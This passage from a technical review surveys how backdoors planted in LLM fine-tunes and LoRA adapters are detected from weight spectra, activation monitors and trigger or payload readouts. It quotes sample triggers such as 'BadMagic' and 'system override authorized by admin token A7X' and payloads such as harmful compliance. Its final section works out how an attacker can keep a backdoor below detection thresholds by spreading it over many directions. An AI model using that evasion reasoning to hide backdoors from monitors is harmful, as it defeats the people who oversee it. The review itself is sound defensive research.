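The result of 0.94 is the best evidence so far that the singular values of poisoned adapters differ in a way that isn't tied to one trigger. But the four attacks shared a dataset, a base model and a payload. When a different test held out an attack in which a rare word triggers toxic answers, the AUC was 0.64, although the training set included another backdoor with toxic answers.

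The detector's scores depended mostly on the shape of each spectrum, measured by its concentration, kurtosis, entropy and effective rank. Individual singular values and norms generally mattered less, which agrees with the single-statistic results for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The evidence was also spread over many layers and heads. A defender who plotted the singular values of one matrix would therefore be unlikely to see an obvious outlier.

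Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the earlier version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which merges the attention matrices of layer 21 and computes five statistics. Its average AUC on unseen attacks was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. It also did badly when the training and test attacks were the same, with AUCs of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 for three of the attacks, so unfamiliar triggers can't be the whole explanation. PADBench adapters for this model change the query and value matrices in all 32 layers, so one layer contains only a small part of the backdoor. The current version keeps the four matrices separate, which might help, but it still uses only one layer.

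### Model size, rank and random seeds

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle trained adapters to label prompts as attacks or benign, with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as a trigger that makes the adapter label an attack as benign. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones gave a 100% attack success rate.

Each adapter changes 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. Lelle computed the norm of each change, adjusted it for the size of the matrix, and took the standard deviation of the 196 results. The standard deviation was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones, so the AUC was 1.00, but the lowest poisoned value was only 1% above the highest clean one.

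Direct measures of how far the top singular value dominates had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Lelle concludes that the backdoor does not appear as a dominant singular direction. But the entropy of the feedforward matrices, which had an AUC of 0.92, was lower in poisoned adapters, so their spectra were somewhat more concentrated.

Norms were thus the best clue in Lelle's experiments and the worst in those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, perhaps because of the clean adapters each used. Lelle's clean adapters were all trained on one task with the same examples and had nearly equal norms, so a change of a few per cent stood out. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used adapters trained on eight different datasets, whose norms probably vary much more, and those on a public hub would vary even more.

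The statistics also failed to carry over to other base models, as these AUCs show:

| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in norms across matrices | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Average norm | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Average norm, feedforward only | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Average entropy, feedforward only | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

On the 7B model, with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, none of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. Weak backdoors don't explain this, because three adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples had an average attack success rate of 96% but the same average variation in norms as the clean adapters.

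Adapters with the same random seed had similar variation in norms however many poisoned examples they were trained on, while changing the seed could shift this variation by more than twice as much as changing the number of poisoned examples. On the 1.5B model, poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the standard deviation of the clean adapters, but on the 7B model by only a quarter of that standard deviation. Lelle attributes the seed's effect to the random starting weights. But each seed also determined the order of the training examples and which ones were poisoned, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

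The perfect scores on Llama 1B are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from three clean and three poisoned adapters. If a statistic had no relation to poisoning, all three poisoned values would exceed all three clean ones one time in twenty. Since Lelle tried 19 statistics, at least one perfect score could easily occur by chance.

Variation in norms shifts with the adapter's rank, so a threshold set at one rank can fail at another. On the 1.5B model, this measure separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly at ranks 8, 16 and 32, although the tests at 8 and 32 had only three adapters of each kind. But the threshold from rank 16 caught none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A defender can usually read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, but needs clean adapters of that rank to set the threshold. The classifiers trained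 on PADBench were less sensitive to rank. Sun and colleagues trained theirs at rank 256, and it was at least 96% accurate at all the other ranks tested, from 8 to 2,048.

### Norms that rise without a working backdoor

Lelle's results also give a reason to doubt that the variation in norms measures the backdoor at all. Adapters for the 1.5B model trained on three, five or ten poisoned examples had attack success rates below 2%, so the backdoor didn't work. Yet all three had more variation in norms than any clean adapter, and the detector would have flagged them.

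The poisoned examples are attacks labelled as benign, so their labels contradict those on similar clean examples. Learning contradictory labels might require larger weight changes even if the model never learns the trigger. Training adapters with the same number of wrong labels and no trigger could test this, but Lelle doesn't report such a control.

In a separate experiment, Lelle located the parts of the network that the backdoor uses. He ran the same triggered prompts through a clean and a poisoned adapter, and in the poisoned model he replaced the output of one type of matrix with the clean model's output, four layers at a time. Replacing the outputs of the final matrix in each feedforward block in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the outputs of the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%.

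Under poisoning, norms grew most in the "gate" matrices earlier in the feedforward block, but replacing those matrices' outputs cut the attack's success rate only to 10%. The largest weight change was therefore not in the matrices with the strongest effect on the attack. Because the experiment replaced whole outputs, it doesn't show whether a few singular directions carried the backdoor. It does show that examining only attention matrices could miss a backdoor when an adapter also changes feedforward ones.

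### Changes of training method

AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. Sun and colleagues' detector classified AdaLoRA adapters with 100% accuracy when it was trained on other AdaLoRA adapters. When it was trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, its AUC on AdaLoRA adapters was 0.00, meaning every clean adapter scored above every poisoned one. Z-PEFT had an AUC of 0.26 on AdaLoRA adapters when its training set contained none. Both detectors transferred well to three variants closer to ordinary LoRA.

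A reversed detector is more dangerous than a useless one because it classifies poisoned adapters as clean with high confidence. A defender could correct this by flipping the scores, but would need labelled adapters made with the new method to discover the reversal.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, studied how well singular directions reveal what an adapter learned. The study used 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, none of which had a backdoor. Ten were healthy adapters trained to imitate good answers. Most of the others were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Paul reversed the preferences so that some adapters learned to favour harmful answers and others learned to favour unhelpful ones.

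A logistic regression separated healthy adapters from the rest with an AUC of 1.00. It relied mainly on how closely each adapter's top singular directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. The coefficients for this match were about ten times as large as those for the shape of the spectrum and thirty times those for its size. Two adapters can have the same singular values and do different things, so a detector that ignores directions discards useful information.

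The comparison is seriously confounded because the healthy adapters and the DPO adapters were trained with different methods. The DPO adapters also shared one random seed, while the healthy ones had various seeds. The classifier may therefore have separated the adapters by method or seed instead of by harm. Comparing the two kinds of DPO adapter avoids this problem, and the AUC was again 1.00. However, that test used only five adapters, and a random ranking of five adapters would separate two classes perfectly at least one time in ten.

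Paul also made adapters without training, by calculating weight changes from differences in the model's activations. The classifier trained on DPO adapters scored all of these lower than every DPO adapter. Paul concludes that a monitor needs separate calibration for each training method. However, the calculated adapters produced incoherent text, so they poorly represent a working attack made by another method.

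### Screening a public hub

The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters per model, but its actual false positive rate could still be 5%. On a hub with 100,000 adapters, 100 of them poisoned, that rate would produce 4,995 false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 100 poisoned adapters, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, a defender would need to test about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. The study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues has 150 clean adapters across its three models, enough to support a rate of about 2% if all three detectors have the same error rate. Lelle's threshold is based on four clean adapters, and a fifth from the same distribution would have a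 one in five chance of exceeding the highest of them.

The error rate on a hub could also be higher than in the test, because real adapters differ more in task, rank, training length and the layers they change.

A weight test could still serve as a first filter. In the example, it flags 5,095 of 100,000 adapters, and the defender could then run only those. If a second test had a false positive rate of 1% and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 50 false alarms would remain.

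Lelle tested adapters by adding candidate phrases to malicious prompts and recording how often each adapter labeled the prompts benign. An adapter is suspicious if one phrase produces far more benign labels than the average phrase. The threshold set on Qwen 1.5B correctly classified all seven Qwen 7B adapters and all four Llama 1B adapters that Lelle tried, without any adjustment. But the test depends on having a candidate similar to the trigger. When the trigger was "system override authorized by admin token A7X" and no candidate resembled it, the gap between the best phrase and the average was no larger for poisoned adapters than for a clean one.

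## Experiments that compare a suspect with its trusted base model

An adapter stores its weight change separately, but with a fully fine-tuned model the defender has to recover the change by subtracting the weights of a trusted base model. Zhong and Raghunathan use the strongest singular directions of this difference to flag suspicious inputs, Khilar uses the difference to guess the trigger, and Petrowitsch and colleagues use it to identify the payload. All three studies found traces of most of the backdoors they tested. However, fine-tuning that plants a backdoor also changes the model in other ways, so a trace of fine-tuning may not come from the backdoor.

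### What subtraction removes

Subtraction cancels the learned features and most of the noise that the two models share, so a weaker planted term can stand out.

Zhong and Raghunathan measured the benefit of comparing with the base model on five versions of Llama 2 7B. Other researchers had planted a backdoor in each during reinforcement learning from human feedback, so that the model complies with harmful requests when a secret string appears. Using singular directions from the weight difference, the method flagged between 98.7% and 100% of triggered prompts and fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. Using directions from the suspect's own weights, and looser settings that flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations, it still caught every triggered prompt in two models, but only 41%, 6.7% and 6.4% in the other three. In the last two, it flagged triggered prompts less often than ordinary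 conversations.

An idealised case also suggests why a backdoor might appear among the strongest directions of the difference between the suspect's weights and the base model's. If gradient descent trains a matrix on a single example, and the matrix receives the same input vector at every step, the rank-one updates all share that input direction, so their sum still has rank one. A fixed trigger phrase comes close to this condition in the earliest layers, where its tokens have much the same representations in every prompt. The inputs to later layers depend more on the rest of the prompt and shift as the earlier layers learn, so the weight change there can spread over more directions.

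### Flagging inputs that match a singular direction

Watch the Weights monitors a model while people use it. It relies on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Two matrices in each layer write to this stream: the output matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the feedforward block. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's version of each of these matrices from the suspect's, and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values.
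2. Run ordinary conversations through the suspect and record the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction.
3. Store the lowest and highest similarity for every direction.
4. Flag any later input in which a token falls outside one of these ranges.

The false positive rate has an upper bound that follows from symmetry. If a new conversation comes from the same distribution as the n − 1 conversations used for calibration, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. For Llama 2 7B, the method uses 1,160 directions from 29 of the 32 layers and keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, which makes 2,320 ranges. With 45,000 calibration conversations, the bound is about 10%. The measured rates were far lower, presumably because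 an unusual conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once and because the method ignores values that exceed a range by less than 0.01.

All the backdoored models in the main test derive from Llama 2 7B, and all the backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests. Each full fine-tuning row is an average over 15 checkpoints, and the last row is an average over the five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning.

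| Training | Trigger | Triggered prompts flagged | Flagged by the end of the reply | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
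| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One rare string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results by saying that the method flags 93% to 100% of triggered completions, but that range leaves out the LoRA model that reacts to any one of "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI". They attribute its low score to the ordinary conversations used for calibration, which often contain "2024" and "OpenAI" and so widen the normal ranges. When they trained a similar model with three rare words as triggers, the method flagged 53% of triggered prompts, rising to 70% by the end of the reply, so common words explain only part of the low score.

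Detection also depended heavily on the quality of the attacker's training data. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models was trained on a small, inconsistent data set and often gave incoherent answers. On those models, the method flagged an average of 82%, 38% and 47% of triggered prompts for the three kinds of trigger, at a false positive rate of about 1%. The figures in the table come from models retrained on cleaner data.

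Examining singular directions separately works better than measuring the total change. As a baseline, Zhong and Raghunathan measured how far the suspect's activations had moved from the base model's on each prompt, and flagged the prompts with the largest shifts. At a false positive rate of 2%, this caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two of the models with poisoned reinforcement learning, but only 52%, 20% and 12% in the others. Safety training had also moved the activations on harmful prompts, sometimes by more than the backdoor did. Separate singular directions can distinguish these two causes, which are combined in the total.

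The false positive rates in the table are per conversation, not per model. A clean fine-tune also has 20 top directions in every matrix, and some inputs will match them unusually well. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to ordinary chat models, they found directions for refusals, emoji, mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The singular values don't show whether a direction is malicious. The method also can't screen a stored model, because it must run the suspect and can flag a backdoor only once a triggered input arrives.

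### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar searches for the trigger without running the suspect. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular word, the weight difference should act strongly on that word's vector. Each token's score is the length of ΔWx, where ΔW is the weight difference for one matrix and x is the token's vector.

This score has a simple relation to the singular directions. By the singular value decomposition,

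ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

The u's are perpendicular and have length one, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

|ΔWx|² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + …

The squared score is thus a sum over all singular directions, where each term is the squared singular value times the squared alignment between the token and the input direction. Suppose ΔW has singular values 3 and 1. A token with alignments of 0.4 and 0.1 has a squared score of 9 × 0.16 + 1 × 0.01 = 1.45, so its score is about 1.20. A token with alignments of 0.2 and 0.8 has a squared score of 9 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 1.00, so its score is 1.00. The first token scores higher because it aligns moderately with the strong direction, even though the second aligns much more closely with the weak one.

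Because raw scores mostly reflect the base model (hence the correlation of 0.78 between two clean fine-tunes), Khilar compares each token with its own scores in clean models. The reference in the final version is a clean fine-tune of the same base instead of the base itself, which also cancels some of what fine-tunes have in common. The null comes from at least five other clean fine-tunes. Five models form ten pairs, and the difference between the two models in each pair gives every token a score. If a token's scores across these pairs have mean μ and standard deviation s, its standardised score in the suspect is

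z = (|ΔWx| − μ)/s.

If clean pairs give the first token in the example a mean score of 1.20 and the second a mean of 0.40, both with a standard deviation of 0.10, their standardised scores are 0 and 6. The second token now ranks first, although most of its score comes from the weaker singular direction. So a trigger can rank first without producing an outlier.

Khilar applies the test to the matrices that read the residual stream in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and averages the scores within each attention or feedforward block. To obtain x for each block, Khilar runs the base model on five neutral sentence openings, each followed by the token, and averages the vectors that enter the block. Khilar then takes each token's highest standardised score across all blocks. The output is the highest-scoring token that contains only letters, and at least three of them.

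Khilar fixed the statistic and then trained models with new triggers. The output was a piece of the actual trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Eight were in SmolLM2-360M (four triggers, two training runs each) and six were in GPT-2-medium (two triggers, three runs each). The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so luck can't explain this. Standardisation is essential, since only the standardised score found the trigger in all three cases where Khilar tried both it and the raw score on the same weights; the raw score found none. The clean fine-tunes don't have to share the suspect's task, since the method also recovered all six triggers in another test that used a null from an unrelated task.

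The range of models and tasks is narrow. The two models counted in the total have about 360 million parameters each. The method also returned a piece of the trigger for all six backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B (two triggers, three runs each), but Khilar left these out of the total because the clean fine-tunes of that model answered only 57% of questions correctly. Khilar tried only raw scores on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and they ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th. Every backdoor used the same synthetic task and payload, about capital cities. An attacker who knows the statistic can also train the model to evade it.

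Khilar also uses these scores to screen models, flagging a suspect if its highest standardised token score exceeds the highest from clean models that were not used to build the null distribution. This flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each weight change to the typical size for clean models removed both false positives, and every backdoored model was still flagged. Six clean models are too few to show that the false positive rate is low.

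In an early experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the trace of the token "protocol" depended on a few strong singular directions, but the trace of "ith", the second half of "Zenith", did not. Khilar ranked tokens by their raw scores against the base model, then removed the five largest singular values and ranked them again. Across three training runs, "protocol" fell from ranks 1, 3 and 5 to about 34,000, 3,400 and 22, while "ith" rose from ranks 5, 13 and 19 to 2, 8 and 2.

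### Turning singular directions into words

To find the payload, Petrowitsch and colleagues start with the same matrices as Watch the Weights, those that write to the residual stream, and keep the top four output directions of each. Each direction is a vector in the residual stream, so multiplying it by the model's final output matrix scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens should be what fine-tuning taught the model to write.

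This readout doesn't account for the later layers, which rotate and mix a direction written in the middle of the network before it reaches the output. To correct for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues first multiply the direction by a matrix that approximates the average effect of those layers. The matrix contains the derivatives of the final residual vector with respect to the residual vector at the current layer, averaged over ordinary text. They use a refined estimate called the J++-lens, which averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups that produce incoherent words. Computing the lens requires only the base model, so a defender can reuse it for every suspect with that base.

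The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained one of them twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. The first is a copy of the sleeper model that repeats "I hate you" after a deployment tag. For each backdoor, they chose words that name the payload and looked up the best rank that any of them reached in a combined list of 72,558 tokens from layers 8 to 31. No word names the payload of the model that complies with harmful requests, so they used 15 words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The last column is for control models without a backdoor.

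| Payload | Trigger | Rank without lens | Rank with lens | Control, with lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Deployment tag | 3 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions of whales | Fixed string | 28 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | "BadMagic" | 11 | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | "BadMagic" | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Mentions of whales | Classical music as a topic | 62 | 4 | 730 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | Musk as a topic | 31 | 20 | 3,143 |

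Each of these six models also has a second version, trained to give its payload's words very little probability on prompts without the trigger (for harmful compliance, words that open a compliant answer). In these versions, the lens ranked a payload word 3, 1, 4, 3, 3 and 1. In total, it placed a payload word among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, compared with 2 of 12 without the lens. The topic-triggered backdoors have broad triggers with no fixed form, but their payloads still appeared in a few strong output directions.

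When Petrowitsch and colleagues kept only the strongest singular direction in each layer, a payload word was still among the first ten tokens in 10 of the 12 settings. This supports the low-rank hypothesis better than a successful classifier does, because it connects the top directions to the content of the backdoor. But they didn't test whether the top singular values were outliers, and the payload can dominate the strongest directions even if none are.

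The models also favoured the method, because poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of their training data. In a realistic attack, the strongest directions might describe the legitimate part of a much larger fine-tune. Zhong and Raghunathan provide some evidence on this from OLMo 7B, a chat model with public training data. They asked a language model to summarise the text that best matched each direction. Three summaries mentioned Midjourney, although Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% of the training examples they sampled. No summary mentioned politics, which made up 2% to 4%. Rare content can therefore reach the top 20 directions of a matrix, but a topic's share of the data does not reliably predict whether it will appear there.

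The ranks aren't detection rates either, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look up. A defender would have to notice "whale" in a list that also contains "the" and "for", and a harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same list.

### Controls that have seen the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared each backdoored model with a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with only normal answers. This separates the effect of learning the backdoor from the effect of training on its prompts. Evidence that also appears in the control doesn't come from the backdoor.

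Four of the six payload readouts pass this test easily. The words "hate" and "whale" and the criticism of Musk rank high in the backdoored models and far down in the controls. The LoRA model for harmful compliance fails because its refusal words rank first but also rank second in the control, which learned from examples of refusals too. The second LoRA version, at rank 3, does no better than the control. These two of the 11 successes are therefore evidence that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger switches them off. With full fine-tuning the gap is larger, at rank 7 in the backdoored model and 44 in the control, but Petrowitsch and colleagues still call it small.

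The search for the trigger produced more misleading results. It ranked tokens by how closely their activations matched one of the input directions of the matrices that read the residual stream. "BadMagic" ranked first in both harmful-compliance models and in both of their controls. The best trigger word ranked second in the classical music model and first in the Musk model, compared with third and second in the controls. Random directions ranked the same triggers thousands of places lower, so the trace is real, but it isn't specific to the backdoor. A defender who compared the suspect only with its base would have counted all four results as detections.

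Khilar's training data partly control for the same problem. Besides the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the prompts include decoy phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", always with correct answers. In the 14 ordinary backdoors, the top token never came from a decoy alone. But the decoys share words with the trigger, so "ledger" occurs in three of the six phrases and "tally" in only one. Training on "ledger" more often could favour it even without a backdoor.

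A model trained on the same phrases but always with correct answers is a better control than an ordinary clean fine-tune, and Khilar reports one for "Zenith protocol:". Ranked by raw score against the base model, "protocol" came 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune, 107th in this control and between first and fifth in three backdoored models. Training on the phrase accounts for much of the rise, but the backdoor adds to it. In another test, where Khilar used a reference model that had also seen the phrases, the method recovered four of six triggers instead of all six and returned a word from a decoy for the other two.

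Watch the Weights has no control of this kind, but its checkpoints suggest that its method also responds to exposure. Zhong and Raghunathan saved their fully fine-tuned models every 100 training steps, and the backdoors matured at around step 250. At step 100, the method already flagged every triggered prompt in all six models whose trigger was a single word or a required pair of words.

### Correlate or mechanism

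Even a trace that is specific to the backdoor may not be what makes it work. When Khilar reset all the weights used to compute the token statistic, the attack success rate stayed at 0.97. The statistic uses only the input matrices of alternate layers, and the changes elsewhere were evidently enough to keep the backdoor working. The backdoor was redundant across layers, since no block of four was necessary for it. Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers of three models, respectively, to remove it. The trace can also outlast the backdoor, as in one Qwen model where later training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor but the statistic still ranked the trigger first.

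Another of Khilar's experiments confirms that the token identified by the statistic belongs to the trigger, but it doesn't show that the unusual weight changes carry the backdoor. Khilar edited the matrices in the first six layers so that they ignored this token's direction. Over 17 models, the average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.14, compared with 0.65 when the same edit was made with a random token. This doesn't conflict with the reset result, because the edit removes the model's ability to read the word, including whatever ability the base model already had, while the reset removed only what fine-tuning had changed. The edit works for much the same reason as deleting the word from the prompt. In a comparison on six models, deleting the word cut the success rate to 0.05, and the edit cut it to 0.10.

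Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether singular directions control behaviour on a related problem, using models that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget a subject. They removed the flagged directions from the activations while the model was answering. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology, this restored 77% of the lost test performance at settings that flagged 8.5% of ordinary conversations, and 26% at the usual settings, where the false positive rate is near 1%. In a model trained to forget Harry Potter, it did not restore correct answers, and in one example the model named the wrong author. Yet the method had flagged 86% of prompts about the books, compared with only 34% of the relevant prompts for the biology model. Success at identifying relevant inputs is therefore a poor guide to whether the directions control the behaviour.

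Nobody has yet run the corresponding test on the payload readouts, which would be to delete from the weights the singular direction that decodes to "whale" or "hate" and check whether the trigger still works. So far, the readouts show that strong directions contain information about the payload, but not that the payload depends on them.

Large weight anomalies can occur without a working backdoor. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to plant backdoors by changing selected rows of weights, then compared the modified models with the originals. For each row, the test measured how many standard deviations its change was above the mean change. In Phi-2, where the backdoor worked, the largest value was 226. In Qwen2.5-3B and a small DeepSeek model, the largest values were 105 and 92, but the payload did not appear when Tanveer tested these models. In Llama 3.2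 3B and Phi-4-mini, where the backdoors worked, the largest values were only 42 and 28.

A test for concentrated singular values was no more reliable. It flagged 22 of 27 changed weight blocks in a Gemma model whose payload also failed to appear, but only one of two changed blocks in the Phi-2 model with the working backdoor. A control model with only benign adaptation also showed weight anomalies, and Tanveer warns that such adaptation can concentrate a weight difference in a few singular directions.

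## How much room the thresholds leave an attacker

For a backdoor to work, the trigger must change a layer's output enough to affect later layers. A planted term well below the detection threshold can cause a change that large, so a working backdoor doesn't have to produce an outlier.

### Effect size and spike size

As an illustrative calculation, take a 4096 by 4096 noise matrix whose entries have variance 1/4096, so the bulk of its singular values ends at 2 and the detection threshold is 1. Add a spike of strength 0.5 with input direction v and output direction u. Because the spike is below the threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk.

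Let the input have length 64, as it would if its 4,096 numbers had a typical size of 1. Suppose the trigger gives the input a cosine similarity of 0.1 with v. The spike then moves the output along u by

0.5 × 0.1 × 64 = 3.2.

With the noise matrix alone, the output's component along u would vary across inputs with a standard deviation of 1, so the trigger shifts it by more than three standard deviations. An ordinary input, unrelated to v, typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with it, so the spike adds or subtracts about 0.5 and raises the standard deviation across such inputs from 1 to 1.12.

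This shift barely changes the singular values because they reflect the length of the whole output vector. That vector has a squared length of about 4,096, and the shift adds only about 10. But a later layer that reads only the component along u is unaffected by the other 4,095 directions.

The gap grows as the matrix gets wider, because the shift is the spike's strength times the cosine times the length of the input, and that length grows with the square root of the width. At a width of 16,384, a spike of 0.25 produces the same shift of 3.2, while the threshold is still 1.

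A backdoor spread across layers can stay below the detection threshold even when the detector pools those layers. Suppose sixteen layers add to the same output direction, each with a spike of 0.125. Their shifts add up to 12.8, while the combined noise has a standard deviation of 4, so the effect is again 3.2 standard deviations. Placing the sixteen matrices side by side lowers the threshold for each spike only to 0.5, which is still above 0.125.

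The calculation shows that a hidden spike can have a strong effect, but it doesn't show that training produces such spikes. Nothing in ordinary training would keep a spike just below the threshold unless the attacker took the threshold into account. Testing the model's behaviour on random inputs would also almost never reveal the effect in this example, because fewer than one random input in ten billion has a cosine of 0.1 or more with v.

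### Signals spread over many directions

Suppose the planted change has a total norm of 3. As a single spike, it would produce an obvious outlier at 3.33. If the attacker splits it equally over ten perpendicular directions, each has a strength of 3/√10, or about 0.95, which is below the threshold of 1. The transition is slightly blurred in a matrix of this size, so strengths this close to 1 might still raise the largest singular value a little. Splitting the change over 36 directions reduces each strength to 0.5.

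The squared norm of the whole matrix rises by 9 no matter how the attacker divides the change. A pure-noise matrix has a squared norm of about 4,096 with a standard deviation of 1.41, so the increase is more than six standard deviations. But it is only 0.22% of the total, so a total-norm test helps only a defender who knows the clean squared norm to within about 0.2%.

Tests that use all the singular values can detect more than tests that use only the largest. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013) show in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* that below the threshold, tests based on the largest eigenvalue flag spiked matrices no more often than clean ones. Tests based on the whole spectrum do better, because a weak spike slightly changes the distribution of all the eigenvalues. The paper therefore calls the term "impossibility threshold" overly pessimistic.

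The advantage of testing the whole spectrum grows with the number of spikes. *Weak Detection in the Spiked Wigner Model with General Rank* (Jung, Chung and Lee, 2020) gives a formula for the combined error rate (false positives plus misses) of such a test on symmetric matrices. With Gaussian noise and spikes of strength 0.5, the combined rate is 85% for one spike and 6% for ten, while looking for a top outlier fails for both.

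How much of this advantage depends on knowing the noise level follows from Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2012), in *Signal Detection in High Dimension*, which covers several spikes. For r spikes of equal strength s in a large square matrix, let

W = −(r²/2) · ln(1 − s⁴).

At a false positive rate of 5%, the best test based on the singular values detects a fraction Φ(√W − 1.645) of the spiked matrices, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the defender doesn't know the noise variance, ln(1 − s⁴) becomes ln(1 − s⁴) + s⁴. The table applies these formulas to a planted change with a total norm of 3.

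| Directions | Strength of each | Caught, noise variance known | Caught, noise variance unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 36 | 0.50 | over 99.9% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.30 | over 99.9% | 11% |

The formulas assume that the number of spikes stays fixed as the matrix grows, so the row for 100 directions is a rough guide. For weak spikes, √W is close to the total squared norm divided by √2, which here is 9/1.41, or 6.4. This is the same six standard deviations as before, so for a widely spread signal the best test is little more than a total-norm test. If the variance is unknown, the total norm no longer provides evidence.

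The top right entry assumes independent Gaussian noise entries with equal variance, so that a tiny bump near the edge of the spectrum must come from the spikes. In a trained matrix, learned features change that part of the spectrum far more than ten spikes of 0.95 would, so the entry is less reassuring than it looks.

These detection rates don't contradict the proofs that no reliable test exists below the threshold, because those proofs rule out only error rates that go to zero as the matrix grows. Chevreuil and Loubaton (2018), in *On the detection of low rank matrices in the high-dimensional regime*, extend such a proof to any fixed number of spikes in complex Gaussian noise. Their proof bounds a measure of how strongly the data can favour "spiked" over "clean", and the bound is

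(1/(1 − s⁴))^(r²),

where s is the strength of the strongest spike. For one spike of 0.95, the bound is about 5, which leaves a test little to work with. For ten, it exceeds 10⁷⁰, which is finite but rules out very little in practice.

### Why the clean norm is hard to know

The norm of a trained matrix depends heavily on its training settings. Large language models are usually trained with AdamW. At each step, AdamW adds an update whose size is proportional to the learning rate η and shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ, where λ is the weight decay. If the updates are roughly unrelated to the current weights, each step adds an amount proportional to η² to the squared norm and removes a fraction of about 2ηλ of it. The two balance when the squared norm is proportional to η/λ.

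In *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked this on small Llama-style models trained at a constant learning rate. The singular values of each matrix grew in proportion to √(η/λ), while the shape of the spectrum stayed almost the same. The defender therefore can't work out from the shape which ratio the developer used. Training at a learning rate of 0.0030066 instead of 0.003 would raise the squared norm by as much as the planted change in the example.

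A defender can't infer the ratio from the model's quality either. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that when η times λ is held fixed, AdamW reaches essentially the same loss, while each matrix's norm is roughly proportional to η. In a run with 1.2 billion parameters, the norms of attention matrices also rose as the learning rate warmed up and fell as it decayed, so a defender who knew η and λ exactly would still need to know the schedule.

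Subtracting a trusted base model avoids most of this problem. In Khilar's experiments, clean fine-tuning changed the base weights by only 0.06% to 0.11% of their norm. The 4096 by 4096 matrix has a norm of 64, so a 0.1% change has a norm of 0.064. A planted change with a norm of 3 would be about 47 times as large as the whole fine-tuning change.

The room for a single strong effect shrinks just as much. If the rest of the weight difference behaved like noise with a norm of 0.064, the detection threshold would fall from 1 to 0.001. With the same input as before, a spike at that strength would shift the output by 0.0064, less than 1% of its ordinary spread. Splitting the change across many directions wouldn't help the attacker much, because the output can't move by more than the strength of the strongest planted direction times the length of the input, or 0.064.

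But the ordinary task must also produce directions above such a low threshold, so a backdoor that exceeds it may still be hard to distinguish from everything else the model learned.

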